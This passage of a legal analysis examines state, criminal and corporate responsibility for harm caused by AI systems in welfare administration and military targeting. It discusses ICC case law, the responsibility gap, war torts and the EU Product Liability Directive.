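Gaeta's argument is stronger. In its commentary, the Commission expressly declines to base attribution on factual causation alone, and a causal test would let an army weaken the case against it by giving its soldiers less control. Boutin's table still shows investigators whose decisions to examine when determining whether there was a breach.

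In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) offers a third view, that international law should treat fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state and attribute their conduct to the state as if they were its organs. She agrees that existing law makes the state responsible through the commander who chose to use the weapon. She makes this proposal because she worries that a commander could face military justice when a very complex weapon malfunctions, even if it had passed its legal review and was deployed in conditions like those of its tests. She borrows the idea from a 1949 ICJ opinion that defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". She accepts that the judges had humans in mind and that her proposal is not current law.

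The unfairness she describes is real, but a state can accept responsibility for an attack without charging anyone. If an honest mistake can excuse a commander, her proposal would also require courts to decide what counts as an honest mistake by a weapon.

The legal scholar Jaemin Lee doubts that the matter is settled. In Lee's view, state responsibility depends on what kind of thing AI is, and it would be problematic to hold owners responsible for systems they no longer knew about or controlled. Rohit Gupta replies in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024) that responsibility can rest on the human acts of deploying and using the system. That answers Lee's objection wherever officials or soldiers deployed the system, because losing control of it later does not undo their decision to deploy it.

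Lee's doubt is stronger if no official deployed the system, for example if a private company's AI agent broke into another country's power grid without instructions. Gupta would then rely on the state's duty to prevent harm from its territory, which he admits is a weaker basis. The government could argue that it did its best or that nobody could have foreseen what the software did. Lawyers have also traditionally defined cross-border harm as physical, which might exclude damage to data.

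### Obligations of result and of due diligence

Breach is usually the harder step to establish. Under Article 12, a state breaches an obligation when its act does not conform to what the obligation requires, so whether there is a breach depends on the primary rule that sets the obligation.

Some rules require a state to achieve a result. An agency whose model discriminated against married women, as the Dutch rule in *Broeks* did, could not defend itself by showing that it had tested the model carefully. Other rules require due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps. A government must exercise due diligence to stop landlords from using discriminatory software to choose tenants, but it is not automatically responsible each time a landlord does so.

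What is reasonable depends on the nature of the activity, the state of scientific knowledge and what the government can afford, according to Verfassungsblog. The standard therefore rises as people learn more about a technology. Coco and Dias, in their work on due diligence and AI, point out that training data may lead to inaccurate or discriminatory results. Now that this is common knowledge, a government would find it hard to call such a result unforeseeable.

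The 2001 articles also determine how long a breach lasts. A mistaken air strike breaches the law when it happens, even though its effects continue. A breach that consists of continuing conduct, such as an agency unlawfully withholding someone's payments, lasts as long as the conduct does. Article 15 covers a series of acts that are wrongful when taken together, such as systematic discrimination. Once enough acts have occurred to establish the pattern, the breach extends back to the first of them.

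### Whether an honest mistake excuses the state

Lawyers disagree about whether an army breaches the principle of distinction if it attacks civilians because of an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska gives the hypothetical example of a military base whose automated defence system flags approaching villagers as a threat. The villagers are fleeing a night attack, carrying machetes for protection, and they ignore lights and audio warnings. The commander asks human sentries to check, they also judge the group hostile, and she gives the order to fire.

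Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that the commander has not breached the principle if she did everything feasible. Whether the bad information came from software or from the sentries makes no legal difference. But if a fully autonomous system had fired without human approval, the state would have breached the law, because a human check was available and nobody made it.

Legal authority for excusing honest mistakes is limited. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but that the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians. In a 2017 case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, England's High Court described the principle of distinction as prohibiting "intentional attacks against civilians", although the outcome arguably did not depend on that point. Under New Zealand's military manual, an attack is not unlawful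 if the commander honestly believed the place was a military target.

Additional Protocol I requires that an attack be wilful to count as a grave breach, but its basic ban on attacking civilians does not include the word "wilful". Gaeta considers that a state can breach many of these rules, including that ban, through an honest and reasonable mistake. Some scholars reply that states often pay victims of mistaken attacks without admitting responsibility, which suggests that the states do not regard the attacks as unlawful. Pacholska rightly finds this argument weak. The United States also paid without admitting responsibility after its 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which many people consider an obvious violation.

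Because the point is unsettled, a lawyer acting for victims should begin by arguing that the army failed to take precautions. A mistake is no defence to the charge that it skipped a feasible check. Claims of mistake also become less convincing when they are repeated. In 2021, UN experts on Yemen were concerned at how often the Saudi-led coalition's investigators blamed "technical error" for civilian deaths when the coalition did not appear to have changed its procedures.

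Human rights law can hold a state responsible for a mistake without blaming the person who made it. *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) concerned British soldiers who shot dead three IRA members in Gibraltar because they had been told, wrongly, that the three could detonate a car bomb at any moment. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this and did not blame them for firing. It still found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. Similarly, if a police officer trusts a false alert from software, the state could be responsible because officials gave her no way to check it, even if she is not to blame.

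A state might also plead force majeure under Article 23. This defence requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. It fails if the state helped cause the situation or assumed the risk of it. Pacholska notes that a simple mechanical fault in a weapon usually qualifies, but a flaw in its design does not. Software errors will seldom qualify if the state knew the error rate when it chose the system.

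### Duties at the design and purchase stage

Boutin's most useful argument is that a state can break the law before its software harms anyone, because responsibility under the 2001 articles requires a breach but not always damage. She relies on three existing duties: to respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law (common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions), to review new weapons, and to take active steps to secure human rights.

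She derives from these a duty to build legal requirements into a system from the start. A state that buys a system must ask the seller how it works and test whether it can comply with the law. If tests show that a targeting system cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the state has to stop developing it or redesign it so that people make that distinction. Neither secrecy nor complexity excuses a state from these duties.

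The duty to review weapons is the firmest of the three because it expressly covers development and acquisition. The other two do not specifically address software design, so a government could accept them in general but dispute what they require of a procurement office. Skipping the tests is still risky for the state because, if harm follows, the missing tests are good evidence that it did not take reasonable care.

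Boutin also considers strict liability for harm from military AI, which she accepts would require new rules. Others have proposed such rules, including the American law professor Rebecca Crootof with her idea of "war torts".

### Companies and allies

Boutin explains that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate companies on its territory, although it is not responsible for everything they do. If regulators receive 300 complaints that a hiring program rejects disabled applicants and do nothing for two years, the state's inaction may be a breach, even though the program's decisions are still attributed to the companies that use it.

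Many sellers operate in several countries. Boutin argues that a government still cannot leave their regulation to another government, because it has to regulate only the companies within its jurisdiction, and only with reasonable diligence.

Allies can share responsibility more directly. Under Article 16, a state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if that state committed it. The ICJ has treated this rule as customary international law. Boutin gives the example of a state that sends an ally lists of possible targets for the ally to check further. If the ally attacks them without adequate human approval, and repeated mistakes make this clear to the first state, the first state becomes responsible for continuing to help.

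The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. This condition is not in the text of Article 16, and it could decide many cases, because a government that supplies targeting software to help an ally win a war may know that some attacks will be unlawful without wanting them to be.

Zigane argues that American aid to Israel appears to meet all the conditions. She cites a policy of supporting Israel's military operations and UN reports that made Israeli violations known to American officials. But supporting a country's operations does not necessarily mean intending to facilitate its violations, and her evidence on AI includes the account of Lavender that the Israeli military denies. Her article is a legal argument by a doctoral researcher, and a court would need evidence about particular attacks and what American officials knew of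 them.

Other rules can be easier to apply. Boutin reads the duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law as covering a supplier that should have known about violations, even if it did not. States disagree about how far that duty extends to the conduct of others. The Arms Trade Treaty forbids its parties to authorise transfers of weapons or components that they know would be used for certain war crimes, and otherwise requires them to assess the risk of serious violations. Boutin argues that these rules cover AI technology that can be used in weapons.

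When several states are responsible for the same act, Article 47 allows an injured state to pursue any of them, but not to recover more than its loss.

### Ending the breach and making reparation

A responsible state must stop a wrongful act that is still going on, even if it pays compensation. If circumstances require, it must also offer assurances that the act will not happen again. Where software is involved, meeting these duties can mean switching off a model, changing a threshold or retraining the staff who use the system.

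The state must also make full reparation for the injury. The 2001 articles provide for three forms:

- Restitution puts things back as they were, for example by restoring a benefit.
- Compensation covers financially assessable damage that restitution does not repair.
- Satisfaction deals with what remains, perhaps through an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach.

The state must pay interest where full reparation requires it. Under Article 32, it cannot use its own law to excuse a failure to make reparation, so a statute protecting the seller's trade secrets would not be a defence.

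States may owe these duties to one another or to the international community as a whole. In the second case, Article 48 allows any state to demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation. Zigane puts the basic rules of humanitarian law in this second category and suggests that other states could respond to unlawful uses of AI by suspending weapons exports or access to digital infrastructure. Whether victims can claim reparation themselves depends on other rules, such as those in human rights treaties.

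### The benefits case

The welfare agency's suspensions are the state's acts, even if the seller's model made the mistake or a reviewer ignored her instructions.

A wrong suspension does not always breach international law. If the agency warns a claimant, hears her objection and restores the money within a week, she may have no remaining complaint. The state is in a weaker position against claimants who received no notice and against any group that the model treats worse than others, because careful testing is no defence to either complaint.

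Because the agency knows about the 8% error rate, it would also find it hard to argue that it took reasonable care. The two reviewers leave 78 of the 80 daily errors in place, or 19,500 in a year of 250 working days. If each error costs a claimant €600 a month for three months, the agency wrongly withholds €35.1 million a year. To give every file ten minutes, it would need 19 more reviewers, who would cost less than €1 million a year at €50,000 each. The agency would still have to test whether they caught more errors, but it could not easily claim that it could not afford a better check.

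If a claimant's benefit was unlawfully suspended, restitution means restoring it and paying the €1,800, with interest where appropriate. If she lost her flat as a result, the state should also compensate her for moving costs and any higher rent. Her own conduct could reduce the amount, for instance if she carelessly ignored a clear letter that would have let her correct the mistake.

### The strike case

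The commander belongs to the armed forces, so all 200 strikes are acts of the state. The dispute will be about the ten mistaken ones.

If the commander had time for the drone checks that would have revealed eight of the ten mistakes and skipped those checks, the state breached its duty to verify targets, whatever she honestly believed. The other two mistakes are harder to judge. Even if she had ordered the checks and removed the eight sites, two of the remaining 192 would still be wrong, and no feasible check would show which. On Pacholska's view those two strikes may be lawful, while on Gaeta's the state has still breached the ban on attacking civilians.

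The state could not plead force majeure for any of the ten, because it knew the system's error rate and assumed the risk.

An ally that supplied the system might be responsible too. Suppose its engineers learned that one in five of the vehicle targets the system proposed at night was wrong, and saw that the army was attacking the proposed vehicles without further checks. If the ally kept sending updates, it would have the knowledge that Article 16 requires, though it could still dispute whether it intended to help with unlawful attacks.

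The state can rebuild houses destroyed in the unlawful strikes. It cannot bring back the people killed, so it would owe compensation for losses such as a dead parent's income. It would also owe some form of satisfaction, such as a public acknowledgement that the people it killed were civilians. To prevent further mistakes, the army could require a drone check before any night-time attack on a vehicle that the system proposes.

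## Holding individuals criminally responsible

A state can owe compensation for a mistaken air strike even if nobody in its armed forces committed a crime. To convict the commander who approved the strike, a prosecutor must also prove what she intended and what she knew, which is harder when software chose the target.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. About 120 states are parties to its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, but China, Israel, Russia and the United States are not. The treaty's *General Principles of Criminal Law* (1998) allow the court to try only "natural persons", so software cannot be a defendant. They also leave state responsibility unaffected, so a commander's acquittal would not defeat a claim against her government.

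### The routes to conviction

Articles 25 and 28 give prosecutors several routes, and each runs into a different difficulty when software selects the target:

| Route | What the prosecutor must show | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Committing a crime (Article 25) | The accused carried it out alone, jointly with others or through another person | The weapon may hit something that nobody chose |
| Ordering a crime (Article 25) | The accused ordered a crime that someone then committed or attempted | An order to attack enemy vehicles is lawful, even if the software then picks a school bus |
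| Assisting a crime (Article 25) | The accused helped "for the purpose of facilitating" it | An engineer usually wants the system to hit the right targets |
| Contributing to a group's crime (Article 25) | The accused contributed intentionally, either to further the group's criminal purpose or knowing that it intended the crime | People who make an honest mistake have no criminal intention for anyone to know about |
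| Command responsibility (Article 28) | Forces under a commander's effective control committed crimes that she knew or should have known about, and she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures | Software has no intentions, so it may be unable to commit a crime |

These difficulties do not protect someone who uses software to commit a crime on purpose. An officer who programs a drone to attack a hospital full of patients is as guilty as if she had fired the missile herself.

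They also matter less when the software finds the right target and officers know what the strike will do. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) describes an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool estimated his location from intercepted calls. The military approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would require destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The paper presents this as an example of AI complicating accountability. But whether an AI tool or a human analyst had found Biari, a prosecutor would face much the same question of whether the officers knew that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive.

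The hard cases are those in which nobody wanted the result. It can be unclear whether a person has acted at all. According to Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Paola Gaeta considers an autonomous weapon's attack to be plainly the state's act, but is less sure that a failure of the system counts as the user's act in criminal law. This doubt hardly matters in the strike case, where the commander approves every strike and the difficulty is her state of mind.

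### What a person has to know

Under Article 30, the court can normally convict only someone who acted with intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The ICC's appeal judges explained those words in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader convicted of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight. The International Criminal Court (2014) noted that the treaty uses the word "will", not "may" or "could". Since nobody can be absolutely certain about the future, the judges settled on a standard of "virtual certainty". They found the trial judges' references to a "risk" that crimes would follow confusing, because the word suggested recklessness, a lower standard under which a person knowingly takes an unjustified risk.

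Article 32 of the Rome Statute excuses a mistake of fact if it means that the accused lacked the required mental element. Scharf and Bazzy ask whether relying on faulty AI intelligence would be a reasonable mistake, but Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable. If an officer carelessly but honestly believes that a school is a barracks, she does not intend to attack a school. Her carelessness matters mainly as evidence of whether she really believed it.

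Other courts may accept a less culpable state of mind than the ICC requires. A grave breach of Additional Protocol I must be wilful, and Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that lawyers usually take "wilfully" to include recklessness. An officer who acted recklessly could therefore be convicted in a national court that applies this standard but acquitted at the ICC.

### Whether a 5% error rate is knowledge

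With a 5% error rate, the commander in the strike case should expect about ten mistakes in her 200 strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500, so she can be more than 99.99% sure that at least one strike will be wrong. But each individual strike has a 95% chance of being right.

A prosecutor would treat the 200 approvals as one plan. Lubanga's plan was to build an effective army, which was not in itself a crime, but the appeal judges considered it enough that carrying it out was virtually certain to lead to the recruitment and use of young children. On this view, the commander knows that her plan will kill civilians, and it does not matter that she does not know which strikes will do so. Similarly, someone who posts 200 parcels knowing that ten contain bombs would have a weak defence in arguing that each parcel was probably harmless.

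The defence would consider each strike separately. The war crime of attacking civilians consists of intentionally directing an attack against them. Bo cites an ICC decision under which this requires direct intent, meaning that the attacker must aim to attack civilians. The civilian status of the people in a building is a circumstance, not a consequence, and under Article 30 a person knows of a circumstance only if she is aware that it exists. The commander believes that each of the 200 buildings is probably a military target, so she is not aware, for any of them, that the people inside are civilians.

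The defence could also say that Lubanga's case was different because it involved virtual certainty that people would commit a crime by recruiting and using children, not that someone would make an honest mistake.

The arithmetic is also a problem for the prosecution. If ten officers approved 20 strikes each, each would have only a 64% chance of approving a mistake, so none would be virtually certain of doing so. Guilt would then depend on how the army divided up the work. Even with a system that was wrong only 0.5% of the time, a mistake would be nearly certain over 2,000 strikes, so a careful general in a long war could be guilty when a careless one in a short war was not.

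The defence has the better argument at the ICC, at least if the prosecutor's only evidence is the error rate. The parcel example shows that a person can know she will kill without knowing whom. But nobody has a lawful reason to post any of the parcels, whereas the commander aims all 200 strikes at what she believes are military targets.

More specific information could change the answer. If a drone shows a family cooking in the yard and no sign of soldiers, and the commander approves the strike anyway, she can no longer rely on the 95%. An officer could also have the required knowledge because the system is very bad. If its matches were wrong 96% of the time, as Detroit's police chief said of his department's facial recognition, an officer who bombed people based on a match would be close to certain each time that she had the wrong person.

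When the system detects vehicles at night, one in five of its proposals is wrong. That error rate is still far from making it virtually certain that any given proposal is wrong. But if a commander keeps approving these proposals without checks, even after reports of dead civilians, her claim of an honest mistake becomes harder to believe. International courts have sometimes inferred an intention to attack civilians when attackers made no effort to distinguish them from fighters.

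Unfortunately, the rule can favour a commander who skips the drone checks, because she avoids learning something that may make a later approval criminal. Skipping the checks breaches the duty to verify targets, but that breach alone is not a war crime.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, before armies had much AI, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias thought it unjust to blame either of them for those actions, which leaves a "responsibility gap".

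In 2007, Robert Sparrow examined who could be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He argued that the programmer may have warned the army of the system's limits and cannot control what it does once it is in use. The commander does not choose the targets, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

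Human Rights Watch (2015) argued on legal grounds that existing forms of accountability are "ill suited and inadequate" for fully autonomous weapons. It pointed out that a conviction gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person punished and helps avoid collective blame.

One reply is that a person always decides to use the weapon. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for that decision and everything that follows from it. This is a good answer to Matthias, because an officer who releases a weapon she cannot predict has chosen to take that risk. It is a weaker answer in criminal law. A court may have to acquit the commander because she lacked the intent the crime requires, even if everyone agrees that she is responsible, in the ordinary sense, for the ten mistaken strikes.

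A second reply is that the responsibility gap predates autonomous weapons. If a soldier destroys a bus that he mistakes for a tank, or a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and hits a block of flats, civilians die and nobody has committed a war crime. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, made this argument in a 2023 article. He thought the gap created by autonomous weapons would be worrying only if it were larger than the one with human soldiers, and he expected machines to misidentify fewer targets.

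### The exchange between Heller and Bo

Replying to Heller in 2025, the international law researcher Marta Bo accepted that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. In her view, armies too often use the word "mistake" to hide failures in how they plan attacks. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens. An analyst feels the commander forced him to give an unrealistic estimate of civilian deaths, while the commander believes she acted on good information, so everyone involved can blame the intelligence.

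Bo also rejected comparing humans against machines, because most armies plan to combine them. A person's mistake may result from the software's, or the reverse. There are few reliable statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's error rate. She shared Elish's worry that whoever was closest to the system would take the blame.

Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered that the comparison has to be made anyway, one kind of combat at a time. He argued that a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon should have to show that it would comply with humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks autonomous weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. On the missing statistics, he pointed to psychological studies of decisions under stress and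 to records of how accurately soldiers shoot. He added that an army can train a machine in far more situations than a soldier, and that it cannot safely give a soldier a realistic fear of death in training.

Heller accepted that people working with machines may trust bad recommendations too much. But he argued that when the recommendations are good, the problem is the person who ignores them. He would want humans in the loop only when the machine cannot be trusted.

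Heller is right that an army needs the comparison to decide which method to use, but the army also has to consider how many strikes it carries out with each method. Suppose human analysts would misidentify 8% of targets and the software misidentifies 5%. If the software lets the army attack 2,000 targets in the time analysts would take to find 200, the number of mistakes rises from 16 to 100, even though the error rate falls.

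Heller did not respond to Bo's strongest argument, which is about criminal responsibility. A prosecutor cannot use a lower error rate to decide who should answer for the mistakes that remain. Bo expects courts to move towards punishing people who took foreseeable risks or failed to supervise a system. According to her article, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system as of 2025. Her prediction may come true in national courts, but the Lubanga judgment is an obstacle to it at the ICC.

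### Treating software as a subordinate

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to use existing law to close the gap. Under Article 28, a military commander can be guilty if she "should have known" about her forces' crimes, which is much easier to prove than virtual certainty. They propose treating AI systems that recommend targets as "digital subordinates", so that the same standard covers the systems' mistakes.

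Command responsibility traditionally involves training subordinates, stopping their violations and punishing offenders. For software, training would mean designing the system to follow humanitarian law and testing it. The commander would also need a way to monitor the system and switch it off. Since nobody can punish software, Scharf and Bazzy would look for the people at fault.

In the strike case, their approach would probably make the commander criminally responsible for the eight mistakes that the drone checks would have revealed, but not for the other two, because no reasonable measure would have revealed them. That seems fair, but the court would be convicting her of a war crime for negligence.

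Treating software as a subordinate is hard to fit into Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which covers crimes "committed by forces" under the commander's control. These crimes require intent, which Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks. If the software has committed no crime, the commander has not failed to prevent one. Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article *A Weapon is No Subordinate* states the objection in its title. Article 22 adds that the definition of a crime "shall not be extended by analogy" and that ambiguities favour the accused. A prosecutor could reply that this applies to the definitions of crimes, not to the rules on who is responsible for them. Judges would still be reluctant to convict a commander by treating a program as a soldier.

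Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders. But a programmer at a software company does not have effective command and control over an army's forces. If he manages other civilians, Article 28 sets a higher bar for convicting him than for convicting a military commander, because he must have known of their crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

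Article 28 works well enough without new theory when a human subordinate commits the crime. Suppose an analyst deliberately raises the scores of families he has a grudge against, and his commander ignores three complaints about him. The resulting killings are his crimes, and the commander may be guilty of failing to stop them.

### Developers and buyers as accomplices

Scharf and Bazzy also suggest treating the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", with the people who built, bought or used it as its accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The prosecutor had charged him as a principal, but the court convicted him as an accessory who had helped supply the attackers with weapons. Scharf and Bazzy see the conviction as a precedent for punishing people who contribute to a system of violence and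 can foresee the outcome.

In Katanga, the fighters at Bogoro meant to kill civilians, and Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers someone who helps such a group while knowing of its intention. A targeting system has no intention, so the precedent does not extend to it. Scharf and Bazzy would include people who "should have known" what they were enabling, but that phrase comes from Article 28, on command responsibility, not Article 25. In 2014 the Katanga judges also read Article 30 as requiring near-certainty that the consequence will occur, and the Lubanga appeal judgment confirmed this later that year.

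The case is more useful against developers who work for people with criminal plans. An engineer who updates a unit's software to help it find the men of a village, knowing that the unit intends to kill them, could be guilty even if he does not share that aim and only wants to keep his contract. But an engineer who hides a test showing that the system confuses ambulances with troop carriers is probably not an accomplice to a war crime if the soldiers who use the system honestly believe that it works. He might be easier to prosecute under national law on fraud or manslaughter.

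Prosecuting a developer is also harder because they may finish work years before a war starts, and the army may retrain the system afterwards. Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen, and warns that this may be impossible to establish if nobody can explain how the system reached its output.

### Punishing recklessness

A more direct solution would be to criminalize reckless attacks on civilians wherever they are not already a crime. In the strike case, a recklessness standard would produce more sensible results than one of virtual certainty. A commander takes an unjustified risk if she attacks vehicles spotted at night, knowing that one in five such identifications is wrong and that she has time to check them. She probably does not if she attacks a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town and the chance of a mistake is one in 80. The court could decide either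 question without considering all 200 strikes together.

Recklessness still requires the commander to be aware of the risk, so an army could protect its officers by never telling them a system's error rate. Legislators could address this by also punishing commanders who use a system without first obtaining its test results. Adding a crime of recklessness to the Rome Statute would require an amendment, and new crimes generally do not apply to member states that reject them. A national parliament can act alone, and many armies can already prosecute soldiers for dereliction of duty or negligent killing. Those offences carry less stigma than a war crime, which suits the commander's conduct.

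Some lawyers would drop the requirement of fault. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake base an argument for strict liability on "joint criminal enterprise", a doctrine that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used. Its widest form makes a member of a criminal plan liable for further crimes that were a foreseeable result of the plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this form requires foreseeability, that the ICC has never applied it, and that Cambodia's war crimes court refused to use it for crimes of the 1970s. They are right to reject strict liability here, because imprisoning a careful commander for the two mistakes that no check could have revealed would punish her for bad luck.

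### War torts

Rebecca Crootof argues that when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, no one should face criminal liability, and the state should instead pay for what she calls a "war tort". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligent driving, for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof's concern is that victims need someone to answer for the harm, even when there is no criminal. The ICC can order reparations only from a convicted person, so victims cannot get them this way if there is nobody to convict. Industrial machinery caused so many accidental injuries in the 19th century that courts had to develop tort law, and Crootof thinks autonomous weapons create a similar need.

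Crootof's 2016 proposal covered serious violations of humanitarian law and argued for strict liability. Under it, the family of someone killed by an unavoidable mistake might still have to argue about whether an honest mistake is a violation at all. In *War Torts* (2022), she removed that obstacle by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts. Hathaway and Squires (2026) explain in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that international law currently often gives victims of lawful attacks no right to compensation, and that victims of unlawful attacks often receive nothing either.

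Suppose each of the ten mistaken strikes kills four civilians and the state has to pay €100,000 for each death. It would owe €4 million, €3.2 million of it for the eight strikes that 33 hours of drone checks could have prevented. That would give the army a financial reason to run the checks, and no court would need to decide what the commander was thinking. Under the 2022 version, the state would also pay for civilians who died beside the 190 military targets.

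A rich state might pay compensation and carry on as before. Compensation also lacks the condemnation by a court that Human Rights Watch values in a criminal trial. Crootof intends war torts to work alongside criminal law, so a commander who watched the family in the yard and approved the strike could still go to prison.

The greater obstacle is getting states to agree. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) favours a permanent system over separate bodies for each conflict, such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine, because separate bodies help only certain victims. But governments have shown little interest in paying for this kind of harm. They have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, and few have entered into force.

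## Claims against companies, and whether an AI system could itself be liable

Someone harmed by software may prefer to sue the company that made or sold it, especially if the government that used it denies responsibility. International law mostly leaves such claims to national law, so the claimant needs a national rule that covers both the company and the kind of loss.

### Why international law rarely binds companies directly

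States have mostly written treaties to bind themselves. A human rights treaty may oblige a state to regulate a company, but the company cannot breach the treaty. Neither the European Court of Human Rights nor the International Criminal Court could hear a case against the company.

States could have given companies duties under international law. Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government, so companies can already hold rights under international law. The usual reason for not giving them duties as well is that a national regulator can inspect a company's offices and fine it. That works badly when the company is abroad, or when the regulator has few staff and no engineers.

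When governments want companies to pay, they usually agree to pass similar national laws. Under the oil spill treaties, for example, a fisherman whose catch is ruined can sue the tanker's owner in a national court. A few judges have gone further and let claims against companies proceed under international law itself. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada let Eritrean mine workers continue a claim that a Canadian company had breached customary international law through forced labour. The parties settled, so no court decided whether it had.

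The UN Human Rights Council set up an intergovernmental working group (IGWG) in 2014 to negotiate a treaty on business and human rights. The group was still discussing the text in December 2024, according to its *Draft report on the 10th session* (2024). One speaker argued that a global standard would stop responsible companies from losing out to careless ones. But recent drafts of the treaty would mainly oblige states to pass laws, so a claimant would probably still need a national law to sue under.

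### The UN Guiding Principles

For now, the main international standard for companies is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a soft-law document that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The Guiding Principles cover the state's duty to protect people from abuse by companies, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy. They use the word "responsibility" for companies to describe what society expects, not a legal duty.

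Under the Principles, what a company should do depends on its connection with the harm. A company that caused or contributed to the harm should help to put it right. If a customer caused the harm using the company's product, and the company did not contribute, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer, but it is not expected to pay.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Principles to governments and companies that buy AI systems rather than build them. The experts said in the United Nations' *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights* that "Businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities". An employer that buys a hiring tool should therefore check for itself whether the tool rejects disabled applicants.

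Buyers do not always accept this. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights describes a fine on Spain's football league for allegedly failing to assess the effects on people's data before stadiums introduced biometric identification. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data.

The Working Group wants companies to set up complaint procedures and to demand documentation from AI suppliers. It suggests that buyers act together, because one small firm has little influence over a large developer. It also recommends moving the burden of proof from victims to businesses and public authorities. This would help claimants more than any other recommendation in the report, since a person turned down by a model usually cannot show how it works, while the company that built it might be able to. The recommendation is not binding, but the EU has partly shifted the burden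 of proof for defective products.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were careful. It expressly treats software as a product, and Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes software supplied through the cloud. The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it commercially.

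The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider, among other things, how any ability to keep learning affects the product. If a care robot learned to lift patients too fast, its manufacturer could not easily defend itself by arguing that the robot was safe on the day of sale.

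Proving a defect in software is hard, so the directive gives claimants several kinds of help:

- If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The judge can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present the material in an understandable form.
- If the company fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
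- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. It generally cannot argue that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was a software update under its control. It also cannot reduce the compensation because someone else made a mistake, or use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

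If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company that sells another firm's software under its own brand counts as a manufacturer.

Under a correction published in May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, although many commentaries still refer to 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and the two sets of rules will run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). It describes Germany as well advanced in passing the necessary law and Spain as at an early stage. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A claimant generally cannot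 rely on a directive directly against a private company, so if her country is late in passing the law, she may have to sue the state for missing the deadline.

Britain may follow. Its Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, but no new law is imminent.

### The losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. A claimant can recover lost money only if the loss results from one of these harms. Someone given the wrong dose by a faulty medical app can therefore claim the wages she loses while in hospital, but she cannot use the directive if an AI agent spends her savings on worthless shares. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the liability of companies that sell agents under their own brand with JPMorgan's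 policy of making the customer bear an agent's losses.

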